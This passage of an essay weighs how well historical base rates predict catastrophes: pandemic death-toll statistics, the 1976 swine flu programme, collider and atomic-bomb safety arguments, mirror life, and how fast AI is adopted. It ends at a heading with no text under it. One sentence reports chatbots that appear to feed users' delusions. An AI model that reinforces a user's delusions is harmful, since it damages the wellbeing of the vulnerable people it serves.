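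These estimates are fairly close given how much their methods differ, and are good enough to show that another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is a serious possibility within most people's lifetimes. They are much less informative about how bad the worst pandemic could be.

### Why the worst epidemic so far is not a ceiling

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. Four of them, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS, account for more than 80% of the deaths. This distribution has a heavy tail, which means that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm.

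Contagion helps explain the heavy tail. Car crashes don't cause more car crashes, so last year's deaths are a good guide to this year's. But an outbreak that doubles ten times grows about a thousandfold, and one that doubles twenty times about a millionfold. The growth rates of epidemics can therefore have a thin tail even though their death tolls have a very heavy one, as Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*.

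Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the largest epidemics, in which the chance of exceeding *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−α). They estimated α at about 0.62. An epidemic ten times larger is then only about four times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the expected death toll than the step before. If this pattern continued without limit, the average death toll would be infinite.

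A disease cannot kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb rescaled the death tolls to make the world population of 7.7 billion correspond to infinity, fitted the curve, and converted the result back. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, this gives an average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record. The recorded average is probably too low because it leaves out epidemics that are possible but too rare to have happened yet.

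The largest epidemic on record is a poor guide to the largest possible one. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people. Under the power law, an epidemic that killed more than that would have a 65% chance of killing at least twice as many, and a 24% chance of killing at least ten times as many. By contrast, if somebody broke the record for the world's tallest person, we would expect them to break it by only a centimetre or so.

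The record also depends on whether we count deaths or the share of the population killed. The Black Death killed about 35% of the people then alive, equivalent to 2.7 billion people in 2020. Cirillo and Taleb get similar results whether or not they rescale every epidemic in this way.

### How good are the data?

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) criticises both the data and the choice of curve. Most of the 72 events come from a Wikipedia list. Only one, the Black Death, began between 735 and 1485, while after 2000 there is about one every two years. Corral attributes this difference mainly to missing records, and names ten Spanish epidemics with over 10,000 deaths each that are not on the list.

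Cirillo and Taleb tested whether poor data could have misled them. They changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, then removed up to seven events, and the tail stayed heavy. But removing events does not show how including epidemics missing from the record would change the result. A 20% change is also too small, since their own table gives a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the Spanish flu.

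Corral also objects that a lognormal distribution fits the data equally well. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and very large events become rare somewhat faster than under a power law. The choice of distribution greatly affects the average. Suppose a pandemic has already killed a million people. The 18 past epidemics that got that far suggest an average final toll of 21 million. The lognormal gives 109 million, and an uncapped power law with α below 1 gives no finite average.

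The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters much less for whether the Black Death is a ceiling. Corral is right that the data do not establish a power law, but a forecaster who accepts his criticism should still expect any epidemic that kills more people than the Black Death to kill many more. Under his lognormal, such an epidemic would have a 59% chance of killing at least twice as many people as the Black Death did, and a 15% chance of killing at least ten times as many.

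We should not trust either curve far beyond the data. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended theirs to a pandemic that kills most of the world's population, and estimated that one would come at least once every 12,000 years on average. Killing half of humanity in a year would take an epidemic nearly 90 times as intense as the Spanish flu. No epidemic in their data comes close to that intensity, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape. Humanity's long survival does not test that assumption either, because such a pandemic could leave billions alive.

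### 1976: preparing for another 1918

Governments have often planned around a single memorable pandemic instead of a long record. The best-documented case is the American swine flu programme of 1976. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the programme from documents and interviews, and Neustadt later used the case to teach officials about precedents.

In February 1976, the Center for Disease Control identified a swine influenza virus in samples from army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. One soldier died, about a dozen fell ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had been infected. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

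The analogy with 1918 was partly sound. The virus was related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, it had spread from person to person, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. But there was no evidence that the new virus would be as deadly. Viruses of this type had been mild when they last circulated among people, in the 1920s. Doctors also had antibiotics by then to treat the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918.

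There was also no evidence that the virus would keep spreading. By March, doctors and laboratories had looked for it elsewhere in New Jersey, in other army camps and abroad, and had found no human outbreak outside Fort Dix. Many experts expected a pandemic anyway because the last two major changes in influenza's surface proteins, in 1957 and 1968, had both led to pandemics. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, also noted that pandemics had come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, but three dates are far too few to establish a cycle.

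Most members of the government's advisory committee privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but they didn't discuss these numbers at their meeting. If a pandemic also had a 2% to 20% chance of being as severe as the one in 1918, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was only 0.04% to 4%. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, then wrote in a memorandum that there was a "strong possibility" the virus would spread widely. Two days later, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that projections showed the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews had apparently doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled.

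Neustadt and Fineberg report that more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine and that the disease never reappeared. The government suspended the programme in December, after doctors linked the vaccine with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and death.

Making the vaccine was a reasonable precaution, even with a 2% chance of a pandemic. The worse mistake was committing at the same time to inject everyone. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered. In their closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that officials could have made the vaccine and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size, before using it.

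Sencer's staff had good reason to object to waiting, because vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity and air travellers could carry influenza across the country in that time. Some state officials later claimed that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak, but that might have been too slow. Alexander's question would still have been useful if the committee had decided not to wait, because officials could have used the answer to decide when to reconsider. Mathews combined the chance that a virus will start spreading between people with the harm it would do if it did. American influenza experts now at least rate the two separately, using a tool described in *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk*.

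### 2020: between two precedents

Before COVID-19, British planners worked from two scenarios. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people in the UK, and an outbreak of any other new disease would kill 200. They based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002–03. By June 2023, the official UK death toll from COVID-19 was more than 225,000, over a thousand times the toll in the smaller scenario.

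Like influenza, COVID-19 spreads through the air and infects many people without causing symptoms. The scale of the influenza scenario was also about right, given its assumption of no effective countermeasures. But planners had concluded from influenza that mass infection was inevitable, so they prepared to cope with illness and deaths rather than prevent them. The UK therefore had no testing and contact-tracing system that it could expand quickly enough.

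SARS was the closer biological relative, but it was a poor guide to how far COVID-19 would spread. Planners assumed that basic contact tracing would contain a new disease as it had contained SARS, but SARS was easier to contain this way because few people had it without symptoms. SARS killed about 10% of those with a diagnosed infection, while COVID-19 killed 1% or less, but COVID-19 did far more harm because it infected so many more people.

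No one could have predicted this particular virus, but planners could have imagined a coronavirus that spread like influenza. SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses from animals, had already killed people. The committee whose advice informed the SARS-based scenario had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that scenario. The pandemic of 1889–94, long known as the Russian flu, may even have been caused by a coronavirus. If so, the historical record already included a coronavirus pandemic, misclassified as influenza. *Pandemic risk*, an earlier study of expected losses, also used only influenza pandemics to estimate how often pandemics happen and how severe they are.

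An official who had run the planning told the inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have needed more staff than were available. Hallett accepts that the UK could not have been fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale, but still calls the gap a fundamental error. That criticism seems fair, because adding a scenario for a disease that spreads like influenza and has no existing treatment would have cost little compared with the pandemic and been useful for many diseases besides COVID-19.

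### Do modern conditions make the record obsolete?

Taleb writes that people should not ignore the general statistics of pandemics by saying "this one is different" without a real reason. There are real reasons, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

In *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, Manheim (2018) argues that the probability of a civilisation-threatening pandemic is more uncertain than earlier analyses suggest. Those analyses treated the near absence of such pandemics as proof that they are rare, which Manheim says neglects selection bias in the historical record and changes in the underlying risk. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, our survival does not create a bias that needs correcting, though gaps in old records still could. The objection about changing risk is stronger because it applies even if the records are complete.

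People now travel faster, live in larger cities, and keep huge numbers of farm animals close together, where a disease can spread among them and then reach humans. Expert witnesses told Hallett's inquiry that new diseases had become more likely to jump from animals to humans in recent decades. Vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance reduce the danger, and most of the 72 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list struck people who had none of them.

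A heavy tail makes it harder for these changes to cancel out. Suppose outbreaks become three times as common, and medicine halves the deaths from each one. With the exponent that Marani and colleagues found, halving deaths lowers the chance that an outbreak exceeds any given very large toll by only about 40%, so the risk of such a toll would still be about 1.8 times what it was. Medicine would have to prevent almost four-fifths of the deaths to offset the tripling of outbreaks.

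Medicine may well prevent that many deaths from bacterial diseases such as plague, which antibiotics can treat. It helps much less in the first months of a new viral disease, before there is a vaccine. So the historical record probably overstates the danger from plague and cholera in countries with good healthcare, and may understate the danger from a new respiratory virus. The uncertainty is larger still for extinction, although modern conditions would need to have raised the natural risk 14- to 870-fold to bring it to 1 in 1,000 a year.

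### Engineered pandemics

We cannot use the history of natural epidemics to estimate how often people will cause one, so any base rate for human-caused epidemics has to come from other evidence. Someone who engineers a pathogen can choose its properties, and an attacker can choose where and when to release it. Some hypothetical organisms, such as mirror life, have no natural counterpart.

Laboratory accidents are one source of pandemic risk. Hallett's table of past pandemics lists the 1977 influenza, which killed about 700,000 people, as not having come from an animal. Many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, human activity has caused at least one pandemic, though one case is a very weak basis for estimating how often this happens.

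Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, started from an earlier estimate that American research on potential pandemic pathogens has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally starting a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 125.

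Even this wide range leaves out some experts' views. The virologist Ron Fouchier, replying in 2015 to a similar estimate, put the chance of a laboratory starting a global outbreak at no more than 3 in a trillion per year of work. At that rate, a hundred such laboratories would together have less than a one-in-a-billion chance each year. Fouchier objected that the other estimate relied on historical accidents and ignored the precautions laboratories now take. Precautions surely help, but accepting a figure that low requires great confidence that several of them will not fail together. A full public record of accidents and near misses would help settle the matter, but as Hallett notes, people are less likely to publicly acknowledge laboratory accidents than infections from animals.

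Secrecy is an even bigger problem with weapons programmes. The Soviet Union continued its programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. When anthrax leaked from a military site in 1979 and killed dozens of people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. No state programme is known to have caused a pandemic, but there have been few programmes and our records of them are incomplete, so this is weak evidence that future ones will be safe. Nor does it help much in estimating the risk from small groups, if technology lets them do what once required a government.

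That leaves expert judgement. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports an informal survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimates for the period up to 2100 were:

| | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than a billion people | 5% | 10% |
| Causes human extinction | 0.05% | 2% |

The respondents thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as a natural one to kill a billion people, but 40 times as likely to cause extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord later put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 0.01% for natural pandemics and about 3% for engineered ones, a 300-fold difference.

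The survey's 0.05% estimate for extinction from natural pandemics is below the ceiling of about 0.1% a century that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from human survival. That ceiling does not apply to the 2% estimate for engineered pandemics, so we cannot use the long record to check it. The survey's respondents were attending a conference on catastrophic risks and were probably more worried than most experts. Even in the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from pathogens.

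## Has nature already tested the danger for us?

An engineered pathogen may have no counterpart in any record, but some new technologies repeat what nature has done for billions of years. If nature has done it without disaster, we seem to have a safety test far larger than any laboratory could run. Physicists have worked out this argument most fully for colliders, machines that smash protons or atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light.

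In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three possibilities in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The collider might create a black hole that swallowed the matter around it. It might trigger vacuum decay, the change in the state of empty space that Tegmark and Bostrom considered. It might also produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many particles called strange quarks. If strangelets exist and have a negative electric charge, one could absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet.

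### Counting cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles, mostly protons and heavier nuclei, that travel through space at very high speed and collide with objects in their path. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) compared these collisions with those at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. They expected the LHC to collide protons with a combined energy of 14,000 GeV (billion electronvolts).

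A cosmic ray needs far more energy than that to produce an equally violent collision, because it hits a proton that is standing still and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy it needs is the square of the collision energy divided by twice the energy in a proton's mass:

14,000² / (2 × 0.94) ≈ 10⁸ GeV.

About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays at or above this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area and its age of 4.5 billion years gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The LHC was due to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth, about a billion times on the Sun, and some 10³¹ times across the visible universe.

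Natural collisions outnumber planned ones by even more for vacuum decay. It would spread at the speed of light, so any collision counts if its effects would have had time to reach us. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that there have been about 10⁴⁷ such collisions between iron nuclei, against 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions at RHIC. That limits the chance of RHIC triggering a decay to about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. RHIC collides gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays. Collisions between two gold nuclei are therefore about 10¹⁰ times rarer, which raises the limit to only about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

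### Debris that flies away

For strangelets, the physicists used the Moon as evidence. It has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, yet it has not turned into strange matter. But an important difference is that RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet could form almost at rest and stay in the surrounding material. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light.

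Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that a strangelet moving much faster than a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. Collisions on the Moon might therefore have produced many strangelets that all broke up before they could stop and grow. Earlier accelerator experiments that fired nuclei at stationary targets have the same weakness as evidence.

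We can include this difference in the calculation. Suppose nature has made *N* similar collisions, the collider will make *n*, and *s* is the chance that a natural strangelet comes to rest intact, relative to the same chance for one made in the collider. The limit on the risk is then roughly

*n* / (*N* × *s*).

If the risk were any higher, we would expect at least one disaster on the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues set *s* at one in a million, slightly below the lowest value from the model they thought most realistic. They then made the count in four ways:

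| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Limit on the risk over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²⁸ | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | No limit |

The collisions most like RHIC's give no reassurance. This is the reference class problem again. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they thought lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets, and that iron was nearly as good as gold for producing them. That is sensible, but it means the reassurance comes partly from theory, not just from the Moon's survival. And if strangelets form only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, as Dar and colleagues assumed in their worst case,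 *s* is practically zero and a larger *N* cannot make up for it.

Dar and colleagues therefore looked for natural collisions like those in a collider. Occasionally two cosmic rays of similar energy meet head-on in space, and any strangelet they made could be slow enough to survive. It would drift with the surrounding gas and eventually become part of a new star. If *p* is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets on average. One could convert the star into strange matter, releasing enough energy to look like a supernova.

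A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae every thousand years. Even if strangelets caused half of those supernovae, *p* could be no higher than 10⁻¹⁹. With 20 billion collisions a year, RHIC would have a risk of at most 1 in 500 million a year, and Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run for 500 million years. But with eight billion people at stake, a risk at that limit would mean an average of 16 deaths a year. The true risk may be far lower or zero. When a danger threatens everyone, though, even a very large number of harmless natural trials may leave an uncomfortably high limit on the risk.

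The new test also misses strangelets that last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but would otherwise decay within a few years. Such a strangelet could stop inside the collider's shielding and begin to grow, but one made in space would decay long before a star formed around it. Its short life would not stop it from destroying the Moon, so a dangerous strangelet would need two convenient properties to escape both tests.

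Jaffe and colleagues found that combination highly contrived, but admitted that observations alone give no completely satisfactory limit, and relied mainly on theory. In one model of how particles clump together, a dangerous strangelet would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways the observational limits could fail, but agreed that these don't affect the theoretical arguments. A theoretical argument could still be wrong, and a good natural test would help guard against that.

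### Dense stars as targets

The LHC raised the same difficulty with black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, it could make microscopic ones. Physicists expect these to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, but nobody has observed the process. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if that expectation were wrong.

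Black holes with an electric charge would be no threat. Electrical forces would slow down any that cosmic rays make, stopping the lighter ones inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun, and both the Earth and the Sun have survived. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would interact only through gravity and could pass straight through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano roughly estimate that it would travel 3 million kilometres through material as dense as the Earth before stopping, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. Most neutral black holes made at the LHC would escape too, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

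They needed a denser target. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs about the Sun's mass into a ball the size of the Earth. The stopping distance there is roughly 1.5 km. In a neutron star, which is denser still, it is a tenth of a millimetre or less.

Heavier black holes are harder to stop, so Giddings and Mangano also calculated how much matter it would take to stop the heaviest one the LHC could make. The black hole would have to cross 0.7 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre along its path if space and time have five dimensions in total, 6.5 × 10¹⁵ if they have six, and 20 × 10¹⁵ if they have seven. A white dwarf with the Sun's mass has 13 × 10¹⁵, and one 10% heavier has 21 × 10¹⁵, just enough to stop the black hole in the seven-dimensional case.

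Cosmic rays would also have to make enough black holes. Giddings and Mangano assumed that all the rays were iron nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes than protons would. Even then, a white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. In the slowest of these cases, a trapped black hole would consume the star within about 80 million years. But they list eight suitable white dwarfs aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years, all with magnetic fields weak enough to let the cosmic rays in.

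They also estimated that a black hole would take about 19,000 times longer to consume the Earth than to consume a white dwarf. If a white dwarf has survived such black holes for 100 million years, the Earth should last nearly two trillion years, and the Sun will destroy it long before then.

With eight or more dimensions, white dwarfs might not stop the heaviest black holes, but those would need around 100 billion years to consume the Earth. Neutron stars provide a further check. Cosmic rays lose energy in a neutron star's strong magnetic field, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars with an ordinary star in orbit nearby. Cosmic rays would hit the companion star, and some of the neutral black holes they made would fly on into the neutron star, unaffected by its field. This test is weaker if nearly all of the most energetic cosmic rays are heavy nuclei.

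The repaired argument is much less direct than "nature has already done it", because it depends on calculations of how black holes form, stop and grow. Giddings and Mangano handled the uncertainty well by assuming the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars, so that errors would tend to make the LHC look more dangerous than it is. I find the result convincing, particularly since it matters only if the standard theory of black hole evaporation is also wrong.

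### When does a natural trial count?

A natural event can test the danger of a new one only if it is at least as severe in whatever quantity causes the harm. For creating exotic particles, that quantity is how tightly the energy is concentrated. Jaffe and colleagues point out that if we measured total energy instead, hitting a baseball would be far more violent than anything a collider does. Choosing the right measure therefore takes some understanding of the mechanism, even when the aim is to rely on observation instead of theory.

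The trials must also be alike at the step that produces the disaster. The speed of the debris is what Bartha calls a critical difference, and comparing only the energies of the collisions would not have revealed it.

How many trials we need depends on whether the danger is a matter of chance. A few ancient hot periods are strong evidence against runaway heating, because passing the threshold would set it off every time. Creating a strangelet would be a rare accident, so a thousand harmless collisions would be almost no evidence that a machine that makes 200 billion is safe.

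Finally, we must be able to tell if a disaster had happened. Exploding stars are good evidence because we can see them from a safe distance. Dar and colleagues also considered strangelets that consumed stars too slowly to cause an explosion. The affected stars would together outshine the normal stars in their galaxy, which we don't see either, and the limit on *p* is the same. But nobody could see vacuum decay and survive, so anyone arguing from past collisions has to address Tegmark and Bostrom's worry about selection.

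### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists faced a similar question but had no natural test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in 1942 that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy from this fusion could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Cosmic rays strike nitrogen with far more energy than a bomb gives each nucleus, but they couldn't serve as a test because they don't heat a large volume of air at once.

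Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, judged a chain reaction very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the detailed argument the following year.

They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons. The electrons give it off as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. They pessimistically assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, but the losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature.

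The ratio of losses to gains, which the three physicists called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 as the air heated to a little over 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, but bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. The physicists still wanted better measurements. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less readily than the physicists had assumed in their calculation.

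The first test could not have settled the question for later bombs. It released the energy of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT, and the largest Soviet bomb, in 1961, released 2,500 times as much. The calculation was better evidence because it covered temperatures that no bomb had reached. It was also unusually easy to check, since the answer depended only on how two rates compared, and researchers could measure the most uncertain quantity without setting off a bomb.

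### Mirror life

Biologists have no such calculation for mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that researchers have made mirror versions of proteins, DNA and parts of a cell's machinery, but no living mirror organism. Scientists think mirror bacteria could be possible within decades.

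In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 other scientists warned that natural defences might fail against mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes using molecules that must fit together, as a right hand fits a right-handed glove. Many of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check rely on a similar fit. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect a wide range of animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to control them.

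Humanity has survived many new diseases, but the pathogens all had the usual handedness, so they did not test the step in our defenses that might fail against mirror bacteria. The apparent absence of mirror bacteria in nature would be reassuring if they had often arisen and died out, but they may never have arisen at all. Ordinary bacteria cannot evolve into mirror ones because too many molecules would have to change at once.

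One objection is that mirror bacteria might starve, since much of the food in nature also has a handedness. The scientists behind the warning reply that some nutrients do not. Other critics worry more about overreacting. CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, asked in a workshop programme how to govern the field "without overhyping risks or stifling beneficial work". Mirror molecules may lead to longer-lasting medicines, and on their own they cannot reproduce. These are good reasons to allow research on the molecules, but they are little evidence of whether a complete organism would be safe.

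The decisions so far reflect that distinction. The 2024 warning led to international meetings, and researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In Think Global Health, some of the signatories called for turning this restraint into lasting policy, since a voluntary promise would not stop a determined attacker. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is proving harder than people might expect. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, describes a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which might help people respond to a release but wouldn't show that the release was harmless.

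Researchers can study how immune cells respond to isolated mirror molecules, much as the Oak Ridge team measured fusion without setting off a bomb. But an infection depends on many defences and on how the microbe grows, so no single measurement would be as informative as the fusion rate was. If immune cells failed to respond to the molecules, that would strengthen the warning. If they did respond, we still wouldn't know whether they could stop a living mirror bacterium, and building one to find out would create the very danger in question.

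## Do earlier technologies show how risky a new one will be?

People also judge a new invention by how earlier ones turned out. Some say an alarm about a new technology is probably false because most earlier alarms were. Others say technologies spread slowly enough for society to adapt. But change has sped up dramatically over thousands of years, and some people take that as a warning.

### Who makes the list of false alarms?

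The claim about false alarms relies on a base rate, so it depends on which warnings we count. Many popular lists of past warnings come from people who set out to collect ones that now look silly, so these lists will consist almost entirely of false alarms, whatever share of all warnings came true.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They found only four in which regulators had really acted against something harmless: the 1976 swine flu programme, and measures against saccharin, irradiated food and a fungal disease of maize. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it, and in some, nobody had regulated anything.

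This doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner started from alleged false alarms instead of all warnings, and their definition leaves out even foolish warnings if regulators ignored them. The agency also favours precaution. But their result is a good reason to distrust the lists people usually cite. To get a usable base rate, somebody would have to decide in advance whose warnings count, then record each one before its outcome was known.

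A list of warnings also leaves out harms that nobody predicted. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the scale they feared. But most observers were surprised by the harms from AI companions and by "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to feed a user's delusions.

### Disasters that people prevented

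Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–600 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. We can't tell from this whether the repairs worked or were never needed, because we would expect few failures in either case.

Other evidence is more useful. Engineers set the clocks forward on test systems and watched programs fail, so the Y2K fault was real. A few failures also occurred in systems that were in use, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But Italy, Russia and South Korea made much less effort to prepare and also had few problems. They benefited from corrections software companies had already made for other customers,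 but their experience still suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary and that the most frightening predictions were wrong.

The ozone layer is a clearer case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to restrict CFCs.

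Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories and found their products over Antarctica, so the simulation is strong evidence that the Montreal Protocol prevented a disaster. If we judged past warnings only by outcomes, we would count the warning about CFCs as false because the disaster didn't happen.

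Suppose that 20 of 100 past warnings concerned real dangers and that people prevented 15 of the disasters, leaving five. If people respond to the next warning as well as they did before, 5% is a reasonable forecast of disaster. The chance is 20% if they ignore it, so the 5% figure is not a reason to do nothing.

### Warnings that people ignored

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and banned asbestos in 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year.

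Leaded petrol has a similar history. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and several workers who made the additive died in 1924. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but American officials found no sufficient reason for a ban. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimate that childhood exposure lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each.

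Midgley also helped to develop CFCs. They were neither poisonous nor flammable, so they seemed much safer than the refrigerants they replaced. Molina and Rowland's warning came more than 40 years later. A list of alarms about new technologies from around 1930 would not include CFCs.

These cases are good evidence that people can underrate harms that build up slowly, especially when a profitable industry is involved. They are weaker evidence about sudden catastrophes, because people had decades to notice the damage from lead and asbestos and correct the mistake. With a more dangerous technology, they might not have that much time.

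### Does slow adoption give people time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from how quickly people adopt new technologies. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They accept that it may transform society, but expect this to take decades because the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations each have their own speed limits. They describe this as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

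Electricity is their main precedent. According to Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), at least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, three decades after the invention of a working alternating-current motor. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economist Paul David's explanation that owners lost money by replacing factories that still worked. Many swapped the steam engine for an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory around the work.

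Part of that delay does not apply to AI, because most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need. But a hospital that adopts AI still has to change its procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The delays may also be getting shorter. An article in the IMF's *Finance & Development* (2025) finds that computing raised productivity much faster than steam power had. So the history of electricity supports the claim that adoption takes longer than invention, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much longer.

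Evidence on adoption so far fits their view fairly well. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but because most used it rarely, it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, draw the same contrast between the number of users and the hours of use. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees, based on American growth, unemployment and wages, that the effect on jobs has been slow. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), Lambert says AI is still marginal in most people's daily lives.

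### What slow adoption doesn't protect against

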